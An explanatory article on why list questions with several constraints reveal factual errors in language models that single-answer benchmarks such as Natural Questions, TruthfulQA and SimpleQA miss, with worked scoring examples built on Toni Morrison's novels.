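# Why list questions with several constraints expose factual errors that single-answer benchmarks miss

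## What a constrained list query asks of a model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers measure how often these models answer factual questions correctly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In a single-answer benchmark, every question has one short accepted answer. For example, the answer to "Which novel did Toni Morrison publish in 1973?" is *Sula*, and a grader marks the model's response right or wrong.

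A constrained list query asks for every item that meets two or more stated conditions, called constraints. For example, "List the novels by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980" constrains the author and the range of years. The correct answer is *The Bluest Eye* (1970), *Sula* (1973) and *Song of Solomon* (1977). This example adapts a query from *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), which tests models on authors' books. The original query asks for "books" instead of "novels", which allows awkward cases such as *The Black Book* (1974), which other people edited and for which Morrison wrote a preface.

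### The answer set

Write $D$ for the domain, the things the question is about, and $C_1, \dots, C_k$ for the constraints, each of which is either true or false of any item. The answer set is

$$A = \{x \in D : C_1(x) \wedge C_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge C_k(x)\}$$

that is, all the items for which every constraint holds. In the example, $D$ is the set of novels, $C_1(x)$ is "Toni Morrison wrote $x$", and $C_2(x)$ is "$x$ first appeared in a year from 1970 to 1980, inclusive". The word "inclusive" matters, because a strict reading of "between" would drop *The Bluest Eye*. Benchmark makers have to settle points like this before they write down a reference list, their own record of the answer set, which may have gaps.

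Ordinary requests also contain "not" and "or". Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) collected 3,357 search queries of this kind in *QUEST*, including "shorebirds that are not sandpipers" and "Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America". Both forms fit the definition, because a negated condition is one more constraint and an "or" can be part of a single constraint. For queries joining two conditions with "and", they chose conditions that each matched more than 50 entries but together matched only 2 to 20. A system that matched one condition perfectly and ignored the other would therefore get most of its list wrong.

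In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) proposed treating a factual question as a set of constraints. Each constraint has a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the response satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. A response is correct if every verifier returns 1, and a factual error if any returns 0. A simple lookup, such as the birth year of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, has only one constraint.

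Under that definition, a response to the Morrison query that names only *Sula* passes both verifiers, since Morrison wrote it and it came out in 1973, but it omits two of the three novels. Checking items one at a time cannot catch this omission, because the requirement to list *every* item is separate from the constraints on each item.

### Four jobs, and which of them a single answer needs

To answer a constrained list query, a model has to produce candidates, check each one against every constraint, leave out any that fail, and decide that the list is complete.

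| Job | "List the novels… between 1970 and 1980" | "Which novel… in 1973?" |
|---|---|---|
| Produce candidates | Bring up all three titles, probably along with near misses | Bring up *Sula* |
| Check each candidate | Match author and year for every title | Match author and year for one title |
| Leave out failures | Drop *Tar Baby*, which came out in 1981 | Commit to one title |
| Decide the list is complete | Establish that no fourth novel qualifies | Nothing to do: the question implies one answer |

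Checking an item and leaving it out are separate tasks because a language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the model writes "*Tar Baby*" and only then "(1981)", the title is already in the answer by the time the model checks the date. A model that first drafts its list in a separate stretch of reasoning can delete the title before anyone sees it.

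A model producing a list of candidates must also avoid duplicates, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with single answers. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is the same book with or without its subtitle, so a model that lists both versions has found only one item. In *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark for systems that search the web, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) treat merging duplicates as a separate skill and report that failures to merge them inflate lists.

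Gupta and colleagues also single out stopping as perhaps the most critical difficulty. The model has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Suppose it has named the three Morrison novels. The query does not give the number, so to justify stopping, the model needs either a complete list of her novels to check or direct knowledge that no other novel appeared in those years. People write that *Song of Solomon* appeared in 1977 far more often than they write that no Morrison novel appeared in 1978. Gupta and colleagues saw some systems stop too early and others pad the list with low-confidence guesses in an attempt to include every answer.

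With a single-answer question, padding the answer is a mistake. Gupta and colleagues count "Canberra or Sydney" as a failure when the question asks for the capital of Australia, because the responder has not chosen. The single-answer format tests whether a model can find a fact and match it to the question. It doesn't test whether the model can judge that nothing else belongs, and it requires only one item from a set that may have many.

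### Closed-book and with context

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state without documents or search, using only its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A closed-book test relies on this knowledge alone. In a test with context, the experimenter puts the relevant documents or a list of candidates into the prompt, the text the model receives.

In the with-context condition that Abdin and colleagues used, the prompt lists all the author's books in their data, with publication dates. The model doesn't have to recall candidates, and it can stop when it reaches the end of the list. It only has to check each book against the constraints and leave out those that fail. A model that does badly closed-book but well with context probably had trouble remembering the books, while one that does badly in both conditions also cannot reliably filter them.

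In its with-context test, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gave models the Wikipedia page an annotator had used to write the question. This is closer to real research than giving models a clean list of candidates, because they still have to find the right table and pick out the right rows.

### Precision and completeness

A list can be wrong in two ways, and so it needs two scores. If $L$ is the list the model gives and $A$ is the answer set, then

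$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|L \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision is the share of the items given that are correct, and completeness is the share of the answer set that the model gave. Most of the research literature calls the latter "recall", a word that invites confusion with recalling a fact from memory. On the Morrison query:

- *Sula* alone has a precision of 1 and a completeness of 1/3.
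- *Sula*, *Song of Solomon* and *Tar Baby* together score 2/3 on both.
- All eleven of Morrison's novels, with no filtering at all, have a completeness of 1 and a precision of 3/11, or about 0.27.

When a question has one right answer and the response gives one answer, precision and recall are either both 1 or both 0. A cautious model cannot give an accurate but incomplete answer, so a single-answer benchmark cannot distinguish a model that leaves things out from one that makes things up.

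### Constrainedness

Some list queries leave more to throw away than others. Abdin and colleagues measure this with constrainedness, the share of candidate items that the constraints rule out. If $S$ of the $N$ items in the domain satisfy the constraints, then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{S}{N}$$

Morrison published eleven novels, three of them between 1970 and 1980, so $\kappa = 1 - 3/11 \approx 0.73$. The constraint "the title is one word" is milder on its own, since six of the eleven pass (*Sula*, *Beloved*, *Jazz*, *Paradise*, *Love* and *Home*), for a constrainedness of about 0.45. Combined with the dates, it leaves only *Sula*, and $\kappa = 1 - 1/11 \approx 0.91$. Over a fixed domain, an extra constraint either raises constrainedness or leaves it unchanged.

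A model that has memorized the whole domain but does not apply the constraints will list all $N$ items, and a share $\kappa$ of them will be wrong. That share is 73 percent when only the dates are constrained and 91 percent when the title must also be one word.

The measure depends heavily on the choice of $N$. The figures above count only Morrison's novels, so the author constraint already fixes the domain. If $N$ counted every novel ever published, both queries would have a constrainedness so close to 1 that the measure could no longer be used to distinguish them. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the domain is hard to estimate. In an older use of the term, Yuksekgonul and colleagues counted only the solutions, for instance how many English words start with "e" and end with "t", and called a question more constrained when it had fewer. By that count, three qualifying novels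 out of eleven and three out of three hundred are equally constrained, although the second case leaves far more novels to reject.

Constrainedness also doesn't measure how hard each constraint is to check. The title alone shows that *Song of Solomon* is not one word, but checking its date requires separate knowledge.

### Why people ask for lists, and why gaps go unnoticed

People often make requests of this form when they have to act on a whole set. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's examples, a researcher asks which countries ratified a treaty before a given year, and a clinician asks which drugs regulators approved for a condition during a certain period. DeepSearchQA includes a request for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, as candidates for a case study. Malaviya and colleagues point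 out that when only a few items qualify, a reader may well want to see all of them.

A reader can catch a wrong item more easily than a missing one, because only the wrong item appears in the list. A reader who doubts that *Tar Baby* belongs can look up its date. To discover that *The Bluest Eye* is missing, the reader has to suspect a gap and go through Morrison's bibliography, which amounts to answering the query again.

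The best evidence that people miss such gaps comes from a study of legal document search, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). Two lawyers were preparing the defense in a large corporate lawsuit, using a searchable database of just under 40,000 documents. They insisted on finding at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not returned, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, an average of 79 percent of the documents returned were relevant, but the searches found an average of only 20 percent of the relevant documents. The 20 percent is an upper estimate, because Blair and Maron sampled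 only the parts of the database where they expected to find missed documents.

The lawyers believed they had at least three quarters of what they needed, but they had about a fifth. Blair and Maron attribute this to users seeing only what the search retrieves, most of which was relevant. The search used keywords, so the 20 percent figure doesn't measure how complete a modern chatbot's lists are. But the explanation also applies well to chatbots, because a list of three correct titles looks the same whether the full set has three members or fifteen.

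People generally notice what is present more readily than what is absent, a tendency psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026), in *Making Absence Visible*, showed 100 people bar charts in which one country or region lacked categories that the others had. When asked how it compared, participants mentioned something absent in 31 percent of responses if the comparison was a world average, and in 50 percent if it was a few specific places. When the researchers asked what seemed to be missing, the figures rose to 88 and 91 percent. Some of that increase must come from the wording, since a question about what is missing invites such an answer. The unprompted figures are more informative, because participants had the comparison that exposed the gap on screen the whole time, while someone reading a chatbot's list usually has no comparison.

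### The claim from 2023

In October 2023, Abdin and colleagues wrote that many benchmarks of simple factual questions had saturated, meaning that good models all scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. They also wrote that "little is understood" about how models handle queries with several kinds of constraint and longer answers. In May 2023, Malaviya and colleagues had made a related complaint about Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real search-engine queries whose questions rarely combine conditions.

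In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's 2026 test of list questions, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5 out of 100, the highest of any model answering closed-book without extended reasoning. A low score on lists could mean that models fail at something single-answer tests don't require, such as determining when a set is complete, or only that an answer with ten parts has ten chances to be wrong.

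## What TruthfulQA and Natural Questions measure, and where their scores stand

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes both Natural Questions and TruthfulQA as saturated. If this is right, low scores on list questions are hard to explain by models not knowing common facts. But the two tests work very differently, and researchers have scored each in more than one way, so the claim of saturation needs checking for each test and scoring method.

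*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses two signs of saturation. One is a top score above 90 percent. The other is a loss of spread. For benchmark $j$ at time $t$, take the standard deviation of the scores of models released at around that time:

$$D_j(t) = \text{SD}\big(\{X_{ij} : |t(m_i) - t| < \Delta\}\big)$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the score of model $m_i$ and $\Delta$ sets how close in time the models must be. On this measure, a benchmark is saturated when $D_j(t)$ approaches zero.

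A narrow spread between models' scores is a more direct sign than a score above 90 percent, and either can appear without the other. If a fifth of a test's stored answers are wrong, good models may all score around 80 percent and never reach 90. One model can also pass 90 percent while its rivals are still far behind.

Many developers have stopped reporting scores on older benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than either sign. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that cost or marketing could also explain an omission.

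### Natural Questions: real searches, answered from Wikipedia

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 300,000 real, anonymized Google queries. Each query has at least eight words, looks like a question, was typed by several people within a short period, and brought up a Wikipedia page in the top five results. An annotator read each question alongside the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, which could be one or more names or phrases, or "yes" or "no". If the page didn't answer the question, the annotator marked nothing. For example, the short answer to "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" is "jet-black".

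In the original Natural Questions task, a system reads a given page and either finds the answer or declines. Five annotators labeled each test question. If at least two of them found an answer, the system had to give one of the marked answers, and otherwise it had to decline. The best of the first systems reached an F1 of about 35 out of 100 on short answers. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the share of answerable questions the system got right. A single human annotator scored 57.5, and pooling the answers of 20 annotators raised this to 75.7.

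Those human scores are low partly because annotators disagree about what to mark. When asked where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 25 annotators gave 11 different answers, all correct. Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the pooled score as the effective upper bound, so a 90 percent threshold makes little sense for this version of the test.

Language models are usually tested on NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions that doesn't supply the Wikipedia page. A program accepts a response only if it exactly matches a stored answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked by hand 12 systems' answers to 301 of these questions. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model answering without access to documents, scored 12.6 percent by exact match and 71.4 percent by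 human judgment. Exact matching rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the stored answer is "1995". Across all 12 systems, half of the wrongly rejected answers meant the same thing as the stored one.

Human judgment also changed the ranking. A search-based system called EMDR² led on exact match with 53.2 percent, but InstructGPT, prompted with example questions and answers, led under human judgment with 75.8 percent. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports a similar gap for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, with about 62 percent by string matching and 80 percent by human judgment.

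A plateau in exact-match scores on NQ-open could come entirely from how answers are phrased, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is saturated. Under human judgment, GPT-4 still got about one question in five wrong in 2023, which left clear room for improvement. The top five systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' sample scored between 71.4 and 75.8 percent. With 301 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so that sample could not rank them, though a larger one might have.

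Newer models very likely score higher. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls Natural Questions too easy for current models, and *HalluLens* (2025) calls it saturated. Recent scores are hard to find, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Haas and colleagues report one. It is plausible that NQ-open is saturated when humans judge the answers, but these papers don't demonstrate it.

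### TruthfulQA: questions that invite a popular mistake

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would get wrong because of a false belief. They wanted to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because they are likely given its training text. They wrote a first batch, tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3, and removed the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

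One TruthfulQA question is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The answer from the smallest version of GPT-3 was that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest version's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Across the benchmark, the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful.

In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model that replied "No comment" to everything would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also judge whether each answer is informative, and they loosely compare the two measures to precision and recall. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58 percent of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21 percent. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94 percent and both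 truthful and informative on 87 percent.

In the multiple-choice form, the model writes nothing. Each question has a set $T$ of true reference answers and a set $F$ of false ones, and the score is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones:

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} p(a \mid q)}$$

In 2021, no model did significantly better than random guessing on this form.

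Multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts that free answers do not. Since the false options repeat popular beliefs, the true options will often be flatter or more hedged, and a model that prefers such wording could score well without knowing the facts. Length also affects the result, because a model's probability for an answer shrinks with every token, which puts a long, careful answer at a disadvantage. One way to check for shortcuts is to hide the question and see whether the model still favors the true options. If it does, it must be relying on their wording.

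The ceiling for TruthfulQA is probably a little below 100 percent. Two outside researchers, working separately, disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researchers' mistakes. Current models are probably near that ceiling, because the questions have been public since 2021 and concern misconceptions that many web pages correct. But Haas and colleagues cite no score when they call the test saturated. Scores on the test's two forms also have to be judged separately, because picking the true answer from a set is easier than producing one unprompted.

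### Wrong, outdated and leaked answers

A test can also stop being informative because its stored answers are bad. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had four experts review a sample of the short answers in Natural Questions. The experts judged 51 percent clearly correct, 33 percent correct but debatable and 16 percent wrong. If a grader follows the stored answers and a share $e$ of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about $1 - e$, or 84 percent here. The actual maximum should be higher, because the test accepts an answer from any of five annotators and the 16 percent error rate is for a single annotator. Even so, Kamalloo and colleagues found errors in NQ-open, such as "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is mestizos.

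Other stored answers were once correct but are now out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the time-sensitive questions from five factual tests, looked up the current answers with an automated search, and compared them with the stored ones as of July 2025. Among these questions, the share with outdated answers was 24 percent for Natural Questions, 37 percent for TruthfulQA and 64 percent for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. These percentages don't apply to the whole tests, which also include questions whose answers don't change.

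An outdated answer key usually makes a good model look worse. SelfAware, another of the five tests, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly says India loses the point. In 70 percent of the study's pairings of a model with a test, the model's answers agreed more with the current facts than with the stored answers. These results mostly contradict Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, who cite the study as evidence that outdated answers inflate scores, although that can happen when a model repeats an old answer.

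The exact figures are less certain than the direction of the result. When annotators checked a sample of the automated lookups, about 90 percent reflected the evidence the search had found. Jiang and colleagues also report that 24.19 percent of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions had outdated answers, and that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lost credit for an up-to-date answer on 24.06 percent of them all. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, which is odd. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the Wikipedia pages the search found, so the answers may have matched partly because the same model produced both.

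Contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data, raises scores. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, explain that benchmark makers normally put their answers online so that others can repeat the test, and developers may then collect that text for training. A model that learned Booth's hair color from a copy of Natural Questions does know that fact, but the test is only a sample of facts. If the model has seen the sampled facts more often than similar ones, its score can't be used to estimate how much else it knows.

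### Single-answer tests that were built to be hard

Short questions with one answer can make a hard test. In 2024, Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent correctly, and o1-preview, the best model tested, answered 42.7 percent correctly. After a further check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the answers in the key were wrong.

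Haas and colleagues still found many problems in SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all its answers were dates. To create SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version, they removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped doubtful answers. These changes made the test easier, so they also discarded questions that all the leading models they checked had answered correctly.

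SimpleQA Verified and TruthfulQA were both built by looking for questions that models fail, so low scores on them overstate how often models get ordinary factual questions wrong. A model that gets half of SimpleQA Verified right should get more than half of ordinary factual questions right.

Closed-book scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6 on a version of F1 that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported plain accuracy of 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research institute Epoch AI lists 74 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and 94 percent for the highest-scoring model it tracks.

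By the 90 percent rule, SimpleQA Verified has saturated a little over a year after its release. Spread is harder to judge because the models that scored 94 and 74 may have been released months apart. In April 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) listed the original SimpleQA among benchmarks approaching their ceiling, which seems early if Gemini 3.1 Pro was typical of the leading models that spring. The paper gives two general reasons. One is that models learn a procedure that lets them solve every instance, but this fits poorly with a test of thousands of unrelated facts. The other, that well-known tests end up in training data, is more of a worry. Epoch AI suspects contamination in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's SimpleQA Verified result.

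Models' scores differ partly because some models are more willing to answer than others. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2 percent of all questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3 percent. But Claude attempted only about a third of the questions, and it got 54.1 percent of those right, close to Gemini's 55.9 percent. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, the institute began telling models in August 2026 that guessing carried no penalty, and it withdrew the scores measured without that instruction. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15 percent to under 1 percent.

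Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search, so the benchmark was close to saturated in that setting from the start. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) use separate tests for models with and without search. Their closed-book test has 2,104 questions, chosen to reflect what many people ask, to be answerable from Wikipedia, and to be difficult for a set of open models. They keep half of the questions private to limit overfitting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 15 models.

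| Model | Closed-book test | Search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The first and last of these models are about 60 points apart closed-book and about 16 points apart with search. As of December 2025, neither test showed either sign of saturation. The two columns come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure what search adds.

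### What a hard question with one answer leaves out

Harder single-answer questions still leave out parts of a list task, and the rules for writing SimpleQA exclude those parts deliberately. Wei and colleagues told question writers not to ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". The final check found a question about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce. The car had appeared in both 2014 and 2015, so they counted the question as faulty. In a list test, those two years would be the answer set. Cheng and colleagues similarly restrict their closed-book test to questions about a single fact. These rules are sensible for a test that a program has to mark reliably.

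Natural Questions is less strict and includes some list questions. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, these accounted for about a fifth of the correct answers that exact matching rejected. One question asks for a list of strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and the stored answer is an incomplete list of six. The human judges accepted a response to a list question if it matched at least one stored answer. A model that named one reserve could therefore get the same credit as a model that named every one, so even the more lenient human-judged scores don't measure completeness.

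TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a model can find every correct item. One of its questions asks what items anyone in the US can legally carry. GPT-3 answered with a gun, a knife or a club, which is false. Naming a single harmless item would have been both truthful and informative. The question tests whether a model can reject a tempting wrong item, which is only part of what a list question with several constraints requires.

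A grader for single answers can penalize omissions when the set of correct items is very small. Haas and colleagues' grading instructions use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. "Malia", which leaves out a daughter, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which invents one, are both incorrect, so the mark doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions.

A large enough collection of single-answer questions could test some of what a list query tests. Asking for the publication year of every Toni Morrison novel would show whether a model can check dates, but not whether it can produce the titles unaided, because each question supplies one. Asking "Did Morrison publish a novel in 1978?" would help show whether the model stops listing novels at the right point. But SimpleQA's rules require a web page that supports each answer, which is hard to find for a "no", and such questions would cover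 only the gaps that the question writer had thought of.

Giordano and Razniewski use the term availability bias for that last problem, in which a test can measure only the knowledge its makers decide to ask about. They instead ask a model for everything it knows about a subject and score the precision and recall of its answer, using 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. This exposes omissions but doesn't test filtering, because the questions contain no constraints. It also makes a complete reference harder to assemble. They check recall against facts from each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. On a sample of subjects, 20 documents held 55 percent of the information in 50 documents and 41 percent of that in 200.

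Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers will also write accurate long ones.

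## How a list is scored, and why strict scores fall as lists grow

Suppose a model answers the query about Toni Morrison's novels of 1970 to 1980 with *The Bluest Eye*, *Sula*, *Tar Baby* and *The Color Purple*. The first two are correct, but *Tar Baby* came out in 1981, and Alice Walker wrote *The Color Purple*. The answer also omits *Song of Solomon*. Depending on the scoring rule, it scores anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

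### Scoring one answer

Abdin and colleagues sort the items in a response into three groups. Satisfying items are by the author and meet the other constraints, unsatisfying items are by the author but break a constraint, and irrelevant items are not by the author.

| Score | How it comes about | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | *The Bluest Eye* and *Sula*, out of 4 items | 0.50 |
| Unsatisfying | *Tar Baby*, out of 4 items | 0.25 |
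| Irrelevant | *The Color Purple*, out of 4 items | 0.25 |
| Precision | 2 right items out of 4 given | 0.50 |
| Completeness | 2 right items out of 3 in the answer set | 0.67 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of 0.50 and 0.67 | 0.57 |
| All-correct | 1 for a perfect list, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The three shares add up to 1, and the satisfying share equals precision. Splitting the wrong items into two groups helps distinguish errors that F1 treats alike. Listing *Tar Baby* suggests that the model can identify Morrison's books but got a date wrong, while listing *The Color Purple* suggests that it confuses authors.

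With $P$ for precision and $R$ for completeness (recall), F1 has two equivalent forms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|L \cap A|}{|L| + |A|}$$

The right-hand form is easier to check by hand. Here it gives $2 \times 2 / (4+3) = 4/7$, or 0.57. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which stops a model from scoring well by listing everything. A list of all eleven Morrison novels would have a completeness of 1 and a precision of 0.27. Their ordinary average is 0.64, but the F1 is 0.43.

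The all-correct score gives no partial credit. Gupta and colleagues use the same rule, which they call "fully correct", and sort the failures into three kinds. A response can contain none of the right items, some of them, or all of them plus something extra. The invented Morrison answer has some of the right items. A list of the three right novels plus *Tar Baby* would have all of them plus an extra.

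The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In Gupta and colleagues' results, GPT-5 with high reasoning was fully correct on 59.4 percent of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 56.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On F1, Gemini led by 76.9 to 73.2. GPT-5 more often gave answers with no correct items (19.9 percent against 12.8), so it received less partial credit.

Researchers usually calculate F1 for each query and then average the scores, which gives a lower figure than calculating F1 from the average precision and recall. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can run programs and search files on their own, could find every matching document in a large collection. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 60.9 percent precision and 81.9 percent recall. Their harmonic mean is 69.9, but the model's average F1 was 64.4, because precision and recall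 were further apart on some tasks than on others.

### Matching a response to the reference list

Before a program can count right items, it has to decide when two strings name the same thing. Abdin and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Split the final list into separate titles, ignoring capitals, punctuation and an opening "The" or "A".
2. Compare each title with every book by that author in their data. Two titles match if one contains the other, or if they are at least 80 percent similar by Levenshtein distance, which counts single-character edits. "Song of Soloman" has one wrong letter in 15 characters, so it is 93 percent similar to the real title and passes.
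3. Label any title without a match as irrelevant.
4. Merge titles that match the same book.
5. Check the constraints. A merged group counts as satisfying if any version of the title in it does.

To measure completeness, the program searches the response for an approximate match to each book on the reference list.

Abdin and colleagues deliberately made these rules lenient, and they say they may be overestimating performance. When a query limits the number of words in a title, they also accept titles one word too long or too short. The containment rule looks riskiest because, taken literally, it would match Gabriel García Márquez's *Love in the Time of Cholera* to Morrison's *Love*. Such mistakes mostly raise a model's score, so they can't explain the low scores.

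Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a different method. Their prompt asks for a numbered list, and a program splits the response at the numbers. It then calculates the word overlap between every item in the response and every item on the reference list, using a measure called ROUGE-1 that runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words). For the Morrison answer, the overlaps are:

| Response | *The Bluest Eye* | *Sula* | *Song of Solomon* |
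|---|---|---|---|
| *The Bluest Eye* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Sula* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Tar Baby* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *The Color Purple* | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. *The Color Purple* shares the word "the" with *The Bluest Eye*, but the algorithm doesn't pair them because *The Bluest Eye* has a perfect match. Finally, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges whether the response's item in each pair is correct. Any unpaired item counts as wrong. The Morrison answer again gets a precision of 0.50, a completeness of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.57.

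Word overlap only determines which items are compared, and the judge decides whether they mean the same thing. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" share one word, which is enough to pair them, and the judge accepts the abbreviation. If two items differ only in the year, 2002 versus 2000, the overlap is high but the judge rejects the pair. Pairing first also saves money, since two ten-item lists need ten judgments instead of a hundred.

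The two methods treat repetition differently. If the response names *Sula* twice, Abdin and colleagues' program merges the copies, and precision stays at 0.50. With one-to-one pairing, the second *Sula* is left unmatched, and precision drops to 2/5, or 0.40. Precision figures from the two benchmarks are therefore not quite comparable.

Some of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's questions also ask for details about each item, and the judge counts an item only if every detail is right. One asks for California stadiums and arenas with more than 15,000 seats that opened between 2017 and 2024, along with the year, city, capacity, type and home team of each. Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five but left out one of Chase Center's two home teams, so that item didn't count. With two correct items, three given and five wanted, F1 was $2 \times 2/(3+5) = 0.5$. If the question had asked only for names, F1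 would have been $2 \times 3/(3+5) = 0.75$.

To test their method, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 items from 571 responses. The judge agreed with people on 93 percent of individual items, and F1 scores from the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.965. The pairing was right 99.7 percent of the time. The judge was consistently a little harsher than people. GPT-5.4's responses in the sample scored 32.8 with the judge and 34.9 with human grading. The correlation would not reveal this, because it only shows that the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

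A simpler method would be to show the judge both complete lists and ask for one verdict. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that such verdicts correlate poorly with human grades, because a judge tends to accept the whole list when most of its items look plausible. This makes sense, since the judge would have to track which items it had matched and notice any that were missing, the same tasks that make list questions hard. A single verdict also can't be broken down into precision and completeness.

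### The arithmetic of a perfect list

All-correct scores fall as lists get longer, even for a model that is equally reliable on every item. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gets one item right, and assume that its success on one item is independent of its success on the others. The probability of getting two items right is $p \times p$, and each further item multiplies the result by $p$ again. For $n$ items,

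$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = p^n$$

| Reliability per item | 1 item | 3 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A model that is right 95 percent of the time would score very well on a single-answer benchmark but still get about 40 percent of ten-item lists wrong under strict scoring. This would happen even if it were as accurate on each list item as on single questions.

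The exponent can also be larger than the number of correct answers. When the prompt supplies a list of candidates, the model must judge every candidate correctly, including those it should leave out, to give a perfect answer. Only three of Morrison's eleven novels meet the date constraint, but a model that judges each novel correctly with probability 0.95 gets the whole list right with probability $0.95^{11}$, or 0.57.

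The independence assumption is usually wrong. A model tends to get all of an author's books right if it has learned a lot about that author, and to miss most of them if it has learned little. Suppose a model gets every item right for 90 percent of authors and gets each item right half the time for the other 10 percent. Its average reliability is still 0.95, but its chance of producing a perfect ten-item list for a randomly chosen author is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.90, compared with 0.60 under independence.

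More generally, if each item is right with probability $p$, the all-correct rate must lie within these limits:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) \;\le\; p$$

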